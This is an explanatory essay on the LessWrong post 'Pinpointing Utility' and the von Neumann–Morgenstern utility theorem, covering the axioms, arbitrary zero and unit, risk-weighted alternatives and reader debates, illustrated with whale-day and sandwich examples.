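# "Pinpointing Utility": what the numbers in a utility function mean

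## What is "Pinpointing Utility", and which theorem does it explain?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. *Pinpointing Utility* is an essay about what those numbers mean. The pseudonymous writer nyan_sandwich published it on 1 February 2013 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and decision-making. It explains the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem, a 1940s result by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem gives the conditions under which such numbers can represent a person's preferences.

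"Pinpointing Utility" is nyan_sandwich's sequel to their own post "Morality is Awesome", which appeared on LessWrong a few weeks earlier. The first post proposed replacing the word "good" with "awesome" in moral talk, on the grounds that "awesome" gets people to judge outcomes instead of actions. In the sequel, nyan_sandwich imagines that a wizard has turned you into a whale and that this rates "10.3 Awesomes", then asks what the number would mean and whether it would tell you that life as a whale is desirable, or how desirable. A self-described engineer and not a mathematician, nyan_sandwich thinks the question has a technical answer and gets it from the VNM theorem.

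### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

In this theory, an outcome is a complete way things could turn out. A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. Most real choices are between lotteries, because most actions can end in more than one way.

Suppose Anna has a free day and can go to a museum or to the seaside. The museum is the same in any weather, while the seaside is lovely in sun and miserable in rain. Give the sunny seaside a utility of 10, the museum 7 and the wet seaside 0. If the chance of sun is 80%, the seaside trip is a lottery, and its expected utility is the average of the two utilities weighted by their probabilities:

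0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

That is higher than the museum's 7, so Anna should go to the sea. If the chance of sun is only 60%, the trip comes to 6 and she should go to the museum. At exactly 70% she is indifferent, meaning she prefers neither option.

The arithmetic is easy once the 10, the 7 and the 0 are assigned. It is harder to explain where those numbers come from and what unit the museum's 7 is in.

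The word "complete" in the definition of an outcome also matters. One commenter complained that nyan_sandwich never defines the term, and that a day as a whale is not an outcome if an outcome is a whole history of the world. The complaint is correct, but the problem is easy to fix. "A day as a whale" has to be shorthand for the world as it would otherwise have gone, with a day as a whale in it.

### Two older answers

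One old answer is that the numbers measure pleasure. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher most associated with utilitarianism, used "utility" to mean roughly happiness, and thought people ought to maximise the total of it. Economists came to use the word to describe how people will act rather than how they should. Friedman (2009) explains in *ambiguity of utility* that when an economist gives an apple a higher utility than an orange, this means only that the person would take the apple if offered both. The two ideas are different, though Friedman expects them to be connected because people generally choose what makes them happy.

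If choices are the only evidence, it is not obvious that utility is a quantity. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how, early in the twentieth century, a group of economists called the ordinalists, including Vilfredo Pareto, argued that utility is only a ranking. If you pick tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer learns the order, but not whether you value tea twice as much as coffee or whether tea has a utility of 5. Utilities of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for milk fit your choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

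A ranking is enough for someone who knows exactly what each action will bring, but not for someone choosing between lotteries. If the museum is given 2 instead of 7, Anna's ranking stays the same. With a 60% chance of sun, the seaside still has an expected utility of 6, which is now higher than the museum's. Both numbers fit her ranking equally well, so if the ordinalists were right, the action that maximises expected utility would depend on which numbers someone chose to write down.

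The philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926, and von Neumann rediscovered the solution and published a simpler version with Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Choices between gambles reveal more than choices between certainties do. If Anna would give up the museum for the seaside only when the chance of sun is above 70%, then the museum's utility is seven tenths of the way from that of the wet seaside to that of the sunny one. On a scale where those two are 0 and 10, the museum is a 7. A 2 would describe someone who chooses the seaside whenever the chance of sun is above 20%.

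### The four axioms

This method works only if a person's preferences are orderly enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions those preferences must meet, called the VNM axioms. The axioms describe preferences between lotteries without using utilities, and they count a guaranteed outcome as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Anna may be indifferent between the museum and a 70% chance of sun at the seaside, but she may not refuse to compare them.
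- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If Anna likes the sunny seaside better than the museum, and the museum better than the wet seaside, she likes the sunny seaside better than the wet one.
- Continuity: if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between A and C is worse than B. Anna gives up the museum if rain is unlikely enough, and keeps it if rain is likely enough.
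- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. If Anna prefers the museum to the cinema, a 50% risk that the car will not start, leaving her at home either way, gives her no reason to plan for the cinema instead.

Schwarz's textbook has a fifth axiom, Reduction, which requires the person to be indifferent between two lotteries that lead to the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, even if one of them has two stages. Other presentations omit this axiom and treat a two-stage lottery as identical to its one-stage equivalent.

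These conditions seem harmless when the choice is between museums and beaches, but less so in other cases. In an exercise by Schwarz, a man named Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. The usual objection to circular preferences is that a trader could charge Maurice a small fee for each swap and lead him back to where he started, with less money. The usual defence is that Maurice has more than three outcomes in mind. Staying at home is cowardly after turning down the mountains but not after turning down Rome, so these are different outcomes and his preferences aren't circular. However, anyone who can redescribe outcomes freely enough can excuse almost any set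 of choices.

Continuity can also seem implausible when one of the outcomes is death. A person who would refuse any risk of death, however small, to eat at a good restaurant instead of a mediocre one violates the axiom. But the axiom requires only that some probability be small enough to accept, and people do accept a small risk of death when they cross roads to get to better restaurants.

### What the theorem concludes

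If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and only then, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. For a lottery that leads to outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + …

The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit (in technical language, up to a positive affine transformation).

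When there are finitely many outcomes, the main idea of the proof is to compare each outcome with the best and the worst. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a chance p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The axioms guarantee that exactly one such p exists.

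In Anna's case the museum has a utility of 0.7. Suppose the cinema has a utility of 0.4, and a friend offers to toss a coin between the two. By Independence, Anna can replace each outing with the seaside lottery she finds equally good. She then has half of a 0.7 chance of the sunny seaside plus half of a 0.4 chance of it, or 0.55 in total, and otherwise gets the wet seaside. By Reduction, the coin toss is worth exactly as much to her as a seaside trip with a 55% chance of sun, so its utility is 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. This averaging follows from the axioms. Once Anna has settled how she feels about the museum and the cinema, the axioms also rule out turning down the coin toss for a seaside trip with a 50% chance of sun.

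Schwarz uses the theorem to argue that people ought to rank lotteries by expected utility. A rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms, so the theorem supplies a function whose expected values match those preferences, and that function is the person's true utility function. Schwarz argues that this isn't circular, even though von Neumann's method derives the utilities from the person's choices, because the method can fail. Someone might rank an outcome between two others but not be indifferent between it and any lottery over those two, and the method finds no utility function for that person.

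The third step is important because anyone who agrees with Bentham that utility is happiness can accept the theorem and still deny that the function it supplies is utility.

### Why VNM utility is not pleasure

The axioms don't cover how an outcome feels. If a runner would rather finish a painful marathon than spend the afternoon in a warm bath, the marathon has the higher VNM utility. nyan_sandwich treats trying to "experience" a utility as a mistake, and one reader of *Pinpointing Utility* took the difference between decision-theoretic and hedonic utility to be the lesson of the post.

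Other readers tried to work out what a hedonic theory would need. One supposed that every event contains independent amounts of pleasure and pain, so that each event is a point on a plane. This leaves open whether an event with one unit of each is better or worse than an event with neither. Subtracting pain from pleasure would settle it, but that assumes the two share a common unit, which is in doubt. Another commenter answered that anyone who has to choose will need some exchange rate between the two. That seems right, and it shows a difference between hedonic and VNM utility. Pleasure and pain might be incommensurable as feelings, but VNM utility leaves no room for incommensurable events, because completeness requires the person to rank the two events or be indifferent between them.

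"Pinpointing Utility" uses "awesome" as its running example. A commenter objected that awesomeness is an emotional reaction while utility is a technical concept, and that getting from one to the other requires an argument. This is a fair criticism of the opening, though most of the rest of the post warns against reading a utility as the strength of a feeling.

According to nyan_sandwich, the theorem leaves open what people should care about, including whether hedonism, utilitarianism or consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences) is correct. A commenter objected that the idea of a utility function already implies consequentialism. The objection has some merit, since a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. But a complete outcome can include the fact that somebody broke a promise, so this is consequentialism only in a weak sense.

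### The post's five conditions

The word "pinpointing" comes from a way of thinking about axioms that was current on LessWrong, in which axioms identify what a conversation is about. *By Which It May Be Judged*, another essay on the site, says that talk about numbers seems to need no axioms only because everyone already has a mental picture of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Utility needs axioms more, because most people picture pleasure or desirability, which is the wrong concept.

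So nyan_sandwich gives five conditions for something to count as utility:

1. A utility is a single real number.
2. Every outcome has one.
3. The utility of a lottery is its expected utility.
4. The preferred action is the one with the highest utility.
5. "No other operations are defined."

The first four conditions describe the numbers that, by the theorem, exist for anyone whose preferences obey the VNM axioms. The conditions are distinct from the axioms, which concern preferences. The post cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", which makes the third condition the central one.

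In the whale example, 10.3 is a real number, and it belongs to the outcome of the wizard's spell. But there is no second outcome to average it with and no action to choose, so the first four conditions give us nothing to do with the number, and the fifth rules out any other use. Asking whether 10.3 is a lot is what programmers call a type error, which means applying an operation to a kind of thing for which it has no meaning, like taking the square root of a surname. Many programming languages catch such errors and stop. A person reasoning about utilities gets no warning, as nyan_sandwich points out, and carries on with numbers that no longer represent anything. The post's list of tempting mistakes includes reading something into the sign or size of a utility and comparing one person's utilities with another's.

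All this depends on the axioms, which nyan_sandwich does not defend at length. The post begins by remarking that most readers find them reasonable, though at least one commenter, who distrusts transitivity, did not. The writer gives a reason for liking them only near the end. It is a strong intuition that preferences ought to be consistent, which must itself be weighed against other intuitions. If the theory causes too much trouble, people may have to give it up. A reader who rejects the axioms can still read the post as an account of what accepting them would commit a person to.

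"Pinpointing Utility" argues that utility encodes one agent's preferences in such a way that probability-weighted averages rank gambles correctly. A single utility value means nothing by itself, and utilities can legitimately be used only for comparisons and for taking expectations. To express a utility as a number, one has to choose reference outcomes and measure one difference in utility against another.

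## What do utility numbers tell you, and what about them is arbitrary?

The proof that a person is free to choose only the zero and the unit of their utility scale takes a few lines. Suppose someone prefers their best outcome, B, to their worst, W. For each outcome x, let p be the probability at which they are indifferent between x and a lottery with a chance p of B and otherwise W. Let V be any function whose expected values match this person's preferences. Options between which the person is indifferent must have the same expected utility, so

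V(x) = p × V(B) + (1 − p) × V(W)

The p in this equation comes from the person's preferences, not from V. Once someone picks numbers for B and W, with the larger number for B, the equation determines the number for every other outcome. A second function U that fits the same preferences obeys the same equation with the same values of p, so V(x) = a × U(x) + b, where a = (V(B) − V(W)) / (U(B) − U(W)). Both differences are positive, so a is positive.

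In the MIT lecture notes *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) proves the result without assuming a best and a worst outcome. Any two outcomes can serve as B and W, as long as the person prefers B to W. If the person prefers some outcome z to both, they are indifferent between B and some lottery over z and W, and the probabilities in that lottery give the number for z.

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If someone multiplies every utility by a positive number a and then adds b, the order of the lotteries doesn't change. Each lottery's expected utility is also multiplied by a and then has b added to it, because the lottery's probabilities add up to 1.

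### What survives a change of scale

*Pinpointing Utility*, by nyan_sandwich, uses a tasty sandwich as the unit for measuring how much better a day as a whale is than a normal day. If a normal day has a utility of 0 and a normal day with a tasty sandwich has 1, a day as a whale has 500. Doubling each number and subtracting 1,000 gives −1,000, −998 and 0. Both sets of numbers describe the same person's preferences, so a claim about this person's utilities has to hold on both scales. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Buchak states the general rule that only what all the permitted utility functions have in common counts as a fact about the agent's utilities.

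| Claim | First scale | Doubled, minus 1,000 | Holds on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whale day is better than the sandwich day | 500 > 1 | 0 > −998 | Yes |
| A 1/500 chance of the whale day, and otherwise a normal day, is as good as the sandwich day | 1 = 1 | −998 = −998 | Yes |
| The step from a normal day to the whale day is 500 times the step to the sandwich day | 500 ÷ 1 | 1,000 ÷ 2 | Yes |
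| The sandwich day has a positive utility | 1 | −998 | No |
| Doubling the sandwich day's utility gives a higher number | 2 > 1 | −1,996 < −998 | No |
| The whale day and the sandwich day add up to more than the whale day alone | 501 > 500 | −998 < 0 | No |

Ratios of differences restate choices between lotteries, so the post's fifth condition doesn't forbid them. The 500 means that the person would swap a guaranteed sandwich for a 1/500 chance of the whale day. Von Neumann and Morgenstern give a simpler example in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, about someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We can learn which of the two preferences is stronger by offering this person either coffee or a coin toss between tea and milk, without asking them to judge the strength of their preferences by introspection. If they take the coffee, the difference in utility between milk and coffee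 is bigger than the difference between coffee and tea.

One of the post's first readers corrected its account of these ratios, pointing out that the difference used as the unit has to be positive. If the unit were a normal day minus a sandwich day, the whale day would come out at −500, and someone maximising these numbers would choose the worst option every time. nyan_sandwich agreed, and the post now tells readers to take the absolute value of the unit.

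A mathematically trained commenter objected to the post's description of a utility function as a space with measurable distances. Mathematicians define it as an equivalence class, the set of all functions that positive affine transformations turn into one another. nyan_sandwich found it easier to think about the gaps between outcomes, measured against one another, which are the same for every function in the class, and conceded that "displacement" was a better word than "distance" because the gaps can be negative. The two descriptions lead to the same choices. The exchange also made clear that when there are only two outcomes, their utilities show only which one the person prefers, because there is no second gap to compare with the first.

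### Temperatures and positions

Everyday temperature scales also have an arbitrary zero and unit. 15°C is 59°F and 30°C is 86°F, so a day that is "twice as warm" as another in Celsius isn't twice as warm in Fahrenheit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the history of heat to argue against economists who thought that utility could never be numerical. At first people knew only that one body felt warmer than another, and any numbers in the right order would have done. Thermometers then fixed everything about the scale except its zero and unit, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. Utility as these economists, the ordinalists, saw it is like temperature before thermometers. Choices between lotteries make utility measurable, as thermometers did for temperature, but the axioms don't supply an absolute zero.

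Von Neumann and Morgenstern also compared utilities to positions in space. You can't add London to Paris, but you can find the point halfway between them, or a third of the way along. Taking an expected utility is like finding such a point.

*Terminology suggestion*, a LessWrong post from May 2013, recommends saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils" because of this distinction. A util sounds like an amount, as a metre is an amount of length, so people add utils and double them. "Degrees" would remind them that the zero is arbitrary as well as the unit. One commenter objected that adding utilities is routine, pointing to the plus signs in the formula for expected utility. The proposer replied that the formula adds utilities multiplied by probabilities that sum to 1. If x and y are utilities, then (x + y)/2 and 2x − y are legitimate utilities, but x + y and 3x − y are not. Adding a constant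 b to every utility raises the first two by b, like everything else on the scale, but raises the other two by 2b.

The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that a probability has no units, so a utility times a probability should still be a utility. That would be right if only the unit were arbitrary, but the zero point is arbitrary too. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 2. Three times the first is more than the second. Subtracting 2 from both gives −1 and 0, and three times the first is now less than the second. In the end the two agreed that differences in utility can be added, but disagreed about how often people who talk of "the utility of a banana" mean the difference between having a banana and not having one.

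The best objection to "degrees utility" is that it might encourage people to compare one person's 54 degrees with another's 34, since anyone can compare the temperatures of two rooms. "Utils" has the same fault, as the proposer pointed out. Other readers doubted that "utils" misleads many people, or thought temperature was a poor analogy because plenty of people believe that 80 degrees is twice as hot as 40. Dates might work better, since most people can see that the year 2000 isn't twice the year 1000 in any interesting sense.

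### Numbers that look good or bad

On the second scale in the table, a normal day has a utility of −1,000. This number is meant for comparisons and averages, and doesn't measure misery. nyan_sandwich imagines a reader objecting to such a scale because it means "experiencing huge disutility" most of the time. To guard against this mistake, the post compares utilities to radioactive material, which people can combine and compare safely behind shielding but which harms anyone who handles it directly.

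The term "zero-sum game" shows that the mistake is not confined to beginners. Game theorists use it for games in which the players' utilities always add up to zero. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, a LessWrong post from 2020, illustrates the problem using matching pennies, a game in which two players call heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins if the calls agree, and the opponent wins if they differ. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the utilities always add up to 1. Subtracting a half from every number makes the sum zero, and so does subtracting 1 from the matcher's numbers alone. In the second version the matcher gets 0 or −1 while the opponent gets 1 or 0, so the game looks unfair, although neither player has any reason to play differently. Multiplying the matcher's original numbers by 100 also leaves the game the same, but the sum is then 100 when the matcher wins and 1 when the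 opponent wins, so it is no longer constant.

However the utilities in a zero-sum game are rescaled, plotting one player's utility against the other's puts all the outcomes on a straight line that slopes downwards, so whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. The post suggests calling such games "completely adversarial". The name matters because people take "zero-sum" to mean that a fixed stock of something changes hands, as in a theft or an election. An election fills a fixed number of seats, but voters and even candidates can all be worse off under one result than under another. Someone who treats it as a zero-sum game in the technical sense will assume that whatever hurts the other side must help their own. Several commenters liked the idea of avoiding this confusion by naming the resource, as in "zero-sum in seats".

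### Does the post break its own rule?

In its conclusions, "Pinpointing Utility" warns against looking at the sign or magnitude of a utility. In the comments, nyan_sandwich gave an example that seems to do that. The whale day has a utility of 1, a sandwich 1/500 and nothing 0, and a deal offers a 1/400 chance of the whale day. The deal is better than the sandwich because 1/400 is more than 1/500. A critic called this a fatal contradiction, because you can't multiply a utility by a probability and compare the result with another utility without using magnitudes.

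Another reader replied that "a 1/400 chance of the whale day" isn't a lottery until you specify what happens in the other 399 cases. Here that outcome is "nothing", which has a utility of 0, so its term drops out of the sum and is easy to forget.

The scale on which a normal day is −1,000, a sandwich day −998 and a whale day 0 makes the omission obvious. Multiplying the whale day's utility by 1/400 gives 0, which beats the sandwich, but so does multiplying it by one in a billion. The full calculation, with a normal day as the alternative, is

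1/400 × 0 + 399/400 × (−1,000) = −997.5

This is slightly better than the sandwich's −998. With a 1/600 chance, the lottery would be worth about −998.3, and the sandwich would be better. On the original scale, the two lotteries are worth 1.25 and about 0.83, and the sandwich is worth 1, so both scales rank the options the same way.

The critic was right about the wording of the rule, because expected utilities can't be calculated without magnitudes. But the theory does rule out treating a magnitude as meaningful apart from the other numbers on its scale. *Utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of asking how much utility an agent has scored over its life, which is an error because any answer could be doubled and be just as valid.

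### What the numbers record

If a whale day is 500 sandwiches better than a normal day, the unit is the difference that one sandwich makes to one normal day, and the 500 measures how willing someone is to gamble for the whale day. It doesn't follow that anyone would trade the whale day for 500 actual sandwiches, since that many would be a burden. According to nyan_sandwich, utilities describe only how a person's preferences respond to uncertainty.

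Utilities are derived from choices between gambles and then used to make choices between gambles, but they are still useful because a few choices determine many others. Suppose you are indifferent between a sandwich and a 1/500 chance of the whale day, and also between a sandwich and a 30% chance of sun on a day that would otherwise be rainy. Then sun is worth 1/0.3 sandwiches, or about 3.3, and you should be indifferent between certain sun and a 1/150 chance of the whale day, a choice you may never have considered. If that result seems wrong, at least one of your first two answers should be reconsidered.

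In the post's hardest example, someone with N years left to live can take a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling those years and a 40% chance of immediate death. If utility is proportional to years, with death at 0, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 2N = 1.2N. That is more than N, so this person should accept, and should accept again each time the offer is repeated. After ten rounds, they would have about a 0.6% chance of being alive, with 1,024 times as many years ahead of them.

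Most people would presumably refuse even the first round. Refusing means 0.6 × u(2N) is less than u(N), so u(2N) is less than about 1.67 times u(N). The 1.67 depends on setting the utility of death to 0. Whatever utility death is assigned, the refusal shows that the second N years add less than two thirds as much utility as the first N.

Someone might have excellent reasons, unconnected with risk, for valuing each year of life as much as the one before, such as expecting the later years to be just as happy. nyan_sandwich answers that such reasons don't bear directly on the utility function. They might persuade the person to accept the gamble, and then the utilities would change. If the person still refuses, the utility of 2N years is not twice that of N, however good the later years are.

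### Does risk aversion need a separate term?

One commenter thought the calculation needs an extra term for the "disutility of risk", which varies from person to person. People who dislike risk, the commenter argued, would want better than even terms before giving up a sure sandwich for a chance at the whale day.

The standard view is that utilities already include a person's caution about risk. If someone prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing, their utility for $50 is more than halfway from their utility for $0 to their utility for $100. Subtracting a further penalty for risk would count the same caution twice. For the same reason, Arbital rejects the idea of diminishing returns on utility, because money can have diminishing returns but utility already measures those returns.

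A large enough flat penalty for gambling would also make a person choose a sure $100 over a coin toss that pays $100 or $101, even though the toss can't turn out worse. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that shifting probability towards better outcomes never makes a lottery worse. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* finds the same violation in models that give gambling a utility of its own, and gives this as the reason economists have built so few of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already asked whether people might like or dislike the act of taking a chance, and concluded that their axioms leave no consistent way to express such a preference. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, thinks that later writers have often misread VNM utilities because they paid too little attention to this exclusion.

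Someone who dreads waiting for the coin to land can count the dread as part of the outcome. That is reasonable if the dread is real, but it brings back the worry about redescribing outcomes too freely.

Buchak has a better version of the commenter's objection. Alice and Bob both prefer $50 to the coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory gives both of them the same kind of utility function, in which the second $50 adds less than the first. This is wrong about Bob if utility is a strength of desire that exists before any choice. But nyan_sandwich takes utility to be only whatever quantity makes a person's choices fit the formula, and on that view there is so far no separate fact about Bob's utility that the theory could get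 wrong.

Buchak turns to choices that no utility function fits. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The first preference requires 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0) to be greater than 0.11 × u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller. In each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical, so this pattern violates Independence.

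The economist Matthew Rabin showed that a problem arises even without such a pattern. Suppose a woman would turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, no matter how rich she is. If she refuses because her utility function flattens as wealth grows, she must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, however large. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse every version of the second.

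Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function r that describes how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better than the minimum. For a lottery with two outcomes, expected utility is the lower utility plus p times the gap between them, where p is the probability of the better outcome. Buchak replaces p with r(p), which never decreases as p rises and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If Bob's r(p) is p² and he values every dollar equally, the coin toss is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25 to him, so he takes the $50. The same function can produce Allais's pattern, for instance if going from nothing to $5 million adds twice as much utility as going from nothing to $1 million.

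In the life-span example, someone with this r who values every year equally puts the gamble at 0.36 × 2N = 0.72N and refuses it. Refusing the gamble therefore shows that someone values later years less only if they maximise expected utility.

Buchak's theory has problems too. If Bob is indifferent between $25 and the coin toss, he should presumably not mind if someone else picks between them at random. But by Buchak's formula, a fair draw between the two is worth only $18.75 to him. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) treats this as a serious fault, while agreeing that expected utility theory forbids too much. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if rational people judge whole courses of action instead of single choices, Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. For example, if Bob evaluates a hundred tosses as one package, each is worth about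 $47 to him, close to the average payoff of $50.

Pettigrew argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020) that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's allows. Buchak responds to this challenge, and to a related one from Rachael Briggs, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020). The dispute is partly about whether rationality requires Independence, which the VNM theorem can't settle because it assumes Independence. The commenter's flat penalty fails, but a reader who finds Bob reasonable has grounds to doubt that utilities alone capture Bob's attitude to risk.

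Even then, the zero and the unit would remain arbitrary. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that a positive affine transformation of the utilities doesn't change any comparison between gambles under either theory. But a whale day would be worth a different number of sandwiches. Someone with Bob's r who would swap a sandwich for a 1/500 chance of being a whale values the whale day at 250,000 sandwiches above a normal day, not 500.

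## How do reference outcomes give a usable scale, and do people's choices fit one?

On the sandwich scale in *Pinpointing Utility*, a normal day is at 0, a sandwich day at 1 and a day as a whale at 500. The post calls the outcome at 0 the "datum", a term from engineering. To place another outcome on the scale, you find a lottery that leaves you indifferent and solve for the missing utility.

Outcomes worse than the datum get negative numbers. If a normal day is as good to you as a lottery with a 90% chance of a sandwich day and a 10% chance of a day with toothache, then 0 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × u(toothache), so the toothache day has a utility of −9.

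### What a few judgements settle

In the post's example, a sunny day has a utility of about 3.33, and a guaranteed sunny day is as good as a 1/150 chance of the whale day.

The axioms give the same answer without any utilities. A 30% chance of sun and a 1/500 chance of the whale day are each as good as a sandwich, so you are indifferent between them. If a ticket carries a 1/150 chance of the whale day, then a 30% chance of getting the ticket amounts to a 1/500 chance of the whale day, because 0.3 × 1/150 = 1/500. You are therefore indifferent between a 30% chance of sun and a 30% chance of the ticket. If you preferred sun to the ticket, Independence would require you to prefer the 30% chance of sun to the 30% chance of the ticket, and likewise if you preferred the ticket. So you must be indifferent between sun and the ticket.

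All these lotteries give a normal day if you lose. If losing gives a sandwich day instead, certain sun is worth only about a 1/214 chance of the whale day, since (3.33 − 1)/(500 − 1) ≈ 1/214. Few people could have guessed this figure, but it follows from the same two judgements.

The more outcomes you compare, the more judgements a scale saves you. When you rank three outcomes, there is one probability of getting the best at which a lottery between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Ten ranked outcomes contain 120 such sets of three. Once you have chosen a datum and a unit, eight judgements place the other eight outcomes on the scale, which determines all 120 probabilities.

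nyan_sandwich also suggests making many judgements at once by adopting a general rule. You might decide that saving n lives is always as good as a coin toss between saving 2n and saving none, so that doubling the number of lives doubles the utility. The more cases a rule covers, the likelier it is that one of them is wrong, and a counterexample is a reason to refine the rule.

### The zero–one scale

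Sandwiches are a poor unit for some decisions. In one of the post's examples, the devil offers you three options: a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, a month as a whale in a lake of fire, or a date with the devil. To score these in sandwiches, you would have to say what tiny risk of the universe ending you would accept for a sandwich. nyan_sandwich compares this to measuring millionths of a degree with a kitchen thermometer.

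The alternative is the scale from the proof of the VNM theorem, which assigns 0 to the worst option (the paperclips) and 1 to the best (the date). On this scale, nyan_sandwich puts the lake of fire at 0.999, which means nyan_sandwich is indifferent between the lake and a lottery with a 99.9% chance of the date and a 0.1% chance of the paperclips.

The 0.001 between the date and the lake is a fraction of the gap between the date and the end of everything, so it can be small even if the lake is dreadful. This answers a reader who found it odd that the date could be "clearly" the best option when the lake was so little behind. If anything, 0.001 is too large, because someone who accepts it would run a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the universe to get the date instead of a month in the lake. The post also scores the options in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of full health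 counts as one. It gives the end of everything about −5 trillion, the lake −50 and the date −1. If utility is proportional to QALYs, the acceptable risk is about 1 in 100 billion. nyan_sandwich admits that the two sets of numbers don't match, and suspects that the lake's 0.999 reflects a failure to grasp how large the worst loss is.

The example is a reply to a commenter on the earlier post "Morality is Awesome", who argued that morality needs a concept of awfulness because people in hell still have choices to make. Choosing doesn't require that concept, because the date ranks first and the same lotteries are acceptable whether the three scores are 0, 0.999 and 1 or −1,000, −999.001 and −999. nyan_sandwich says the decision has the same form as choosing lunch from a bacon sandwich, a turkey sandwich and a handful of dirt.

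"Pinpointing Utility" accounts for the intuition that the choice in hell matters more than lunch by saying that importance comes in when decisions compete for the same resources. If you have one hour to think about both, you should spend it on the devil's offer, and to work that out you need both decisions on one scale. The lunches would then be close together and the devil's options far apart. "Awful" would mean only "low on this scale", so it still wouldn't be a separate concept.

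Another reader asked what the 0.999 is for, since you would obviously choose the option with a score of 1. The number matters only when some option is uncertain. If the date carries a 0.2% risk that the devil releases the paperclip machine anyway, it is worth 0.998, so the lake, at 0.999, is the better choice.

nyan_sandwich calls these numbers "dimensionless", by analogy with quantities such as the Reynolds number, which combines a fluid's speed, density and viscosity with the size of an object in its path. Behind an obstacle, swirls break away when this number is between about 40 and 1,000, whatever the fluid. The post hopes that dimensionless utilities will reveal similar regularities across decisions. A commenter objected that nothing cancels out here. The unit is still a difference between two of the options, and nyan_sandwich has merely stopped writing it down.

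A third commenter sorted this out with a formula. The lake's score is

(u(lake) − u(paperclips)) / (u(date) − u(paperclips))

This score is a ratio of two differences in utility, so it has no unit and doesn't change if you move the zero point or rescale the utilities. But it depends on three outcomes. If the devil withdraws the paperclip machine, the lake becomes the worst option and its score drops from 0.999 to 0, although your opinion of the lake hasn't changed. The word "dimensionless" is defensible, but the comparison with the Reynolds number is too strong, because two outcomes that score 0.999 in different decisions may have nothing in common except the odds at which you would gamble.

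### Why utilities belong to whole outcomes

Even if one sandwich is worth a 1/500 chance of the whale day, two sandwiches are not necessarily worth a 1/250 chance, because the second might add less than the first, or nothing. Similarly, if a sandwich and a 30% chance of sun are each worth a 1/500 chance of the whale day on their own, a day with both is not necessarily worth a 1/250 chance, because you might find eating bread in the sun disgusting.

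In practice, people do want to add up the parts of an outcome, and the post has a test for when they may. Compare two lotteries:

- a 50% chance of sun and a sandwich together, and a 50% chance of neither
- a 50% chance of sun alone, and a 50% chance of a sandwich alone

Both give you an even chance of sun and an even chance of a sandwich. They differ only in whether the two come together. If you are indifferent, then with "neither" at 0,

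0.5 × u(both) = 0.5 × u(sun) + 0.5 × u(sandwich)

so u(both) is 3.33 + 1 = 4.33, and the parts add up. Someone who loves picnics prefers the first lottery, because a sandwich adds more on a sunny day. Someone who hates bread in the sun prefers the second. The result can also depend on other conditions, such as whether you are hungry, so passing the test once doesn't license adding sandwiches to everything.

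The warning about whole outcomes applies to the whale day itself. A commenter had complained that it isn't a complete outcome, and nyan_sandwich replied that the phrase stands for a lottery over all the histories that contain such a day and fit what you have observed so far. The commenter still objected that if a wizard turns you into a whale, you probably live in a world with magic, and what magic will do for the rest of time matters far more than one day in the sea. nyan_sandwich conceded this and stipulated that wizards are common enough that the spell wouldn't greatly change your beliefs about the world.

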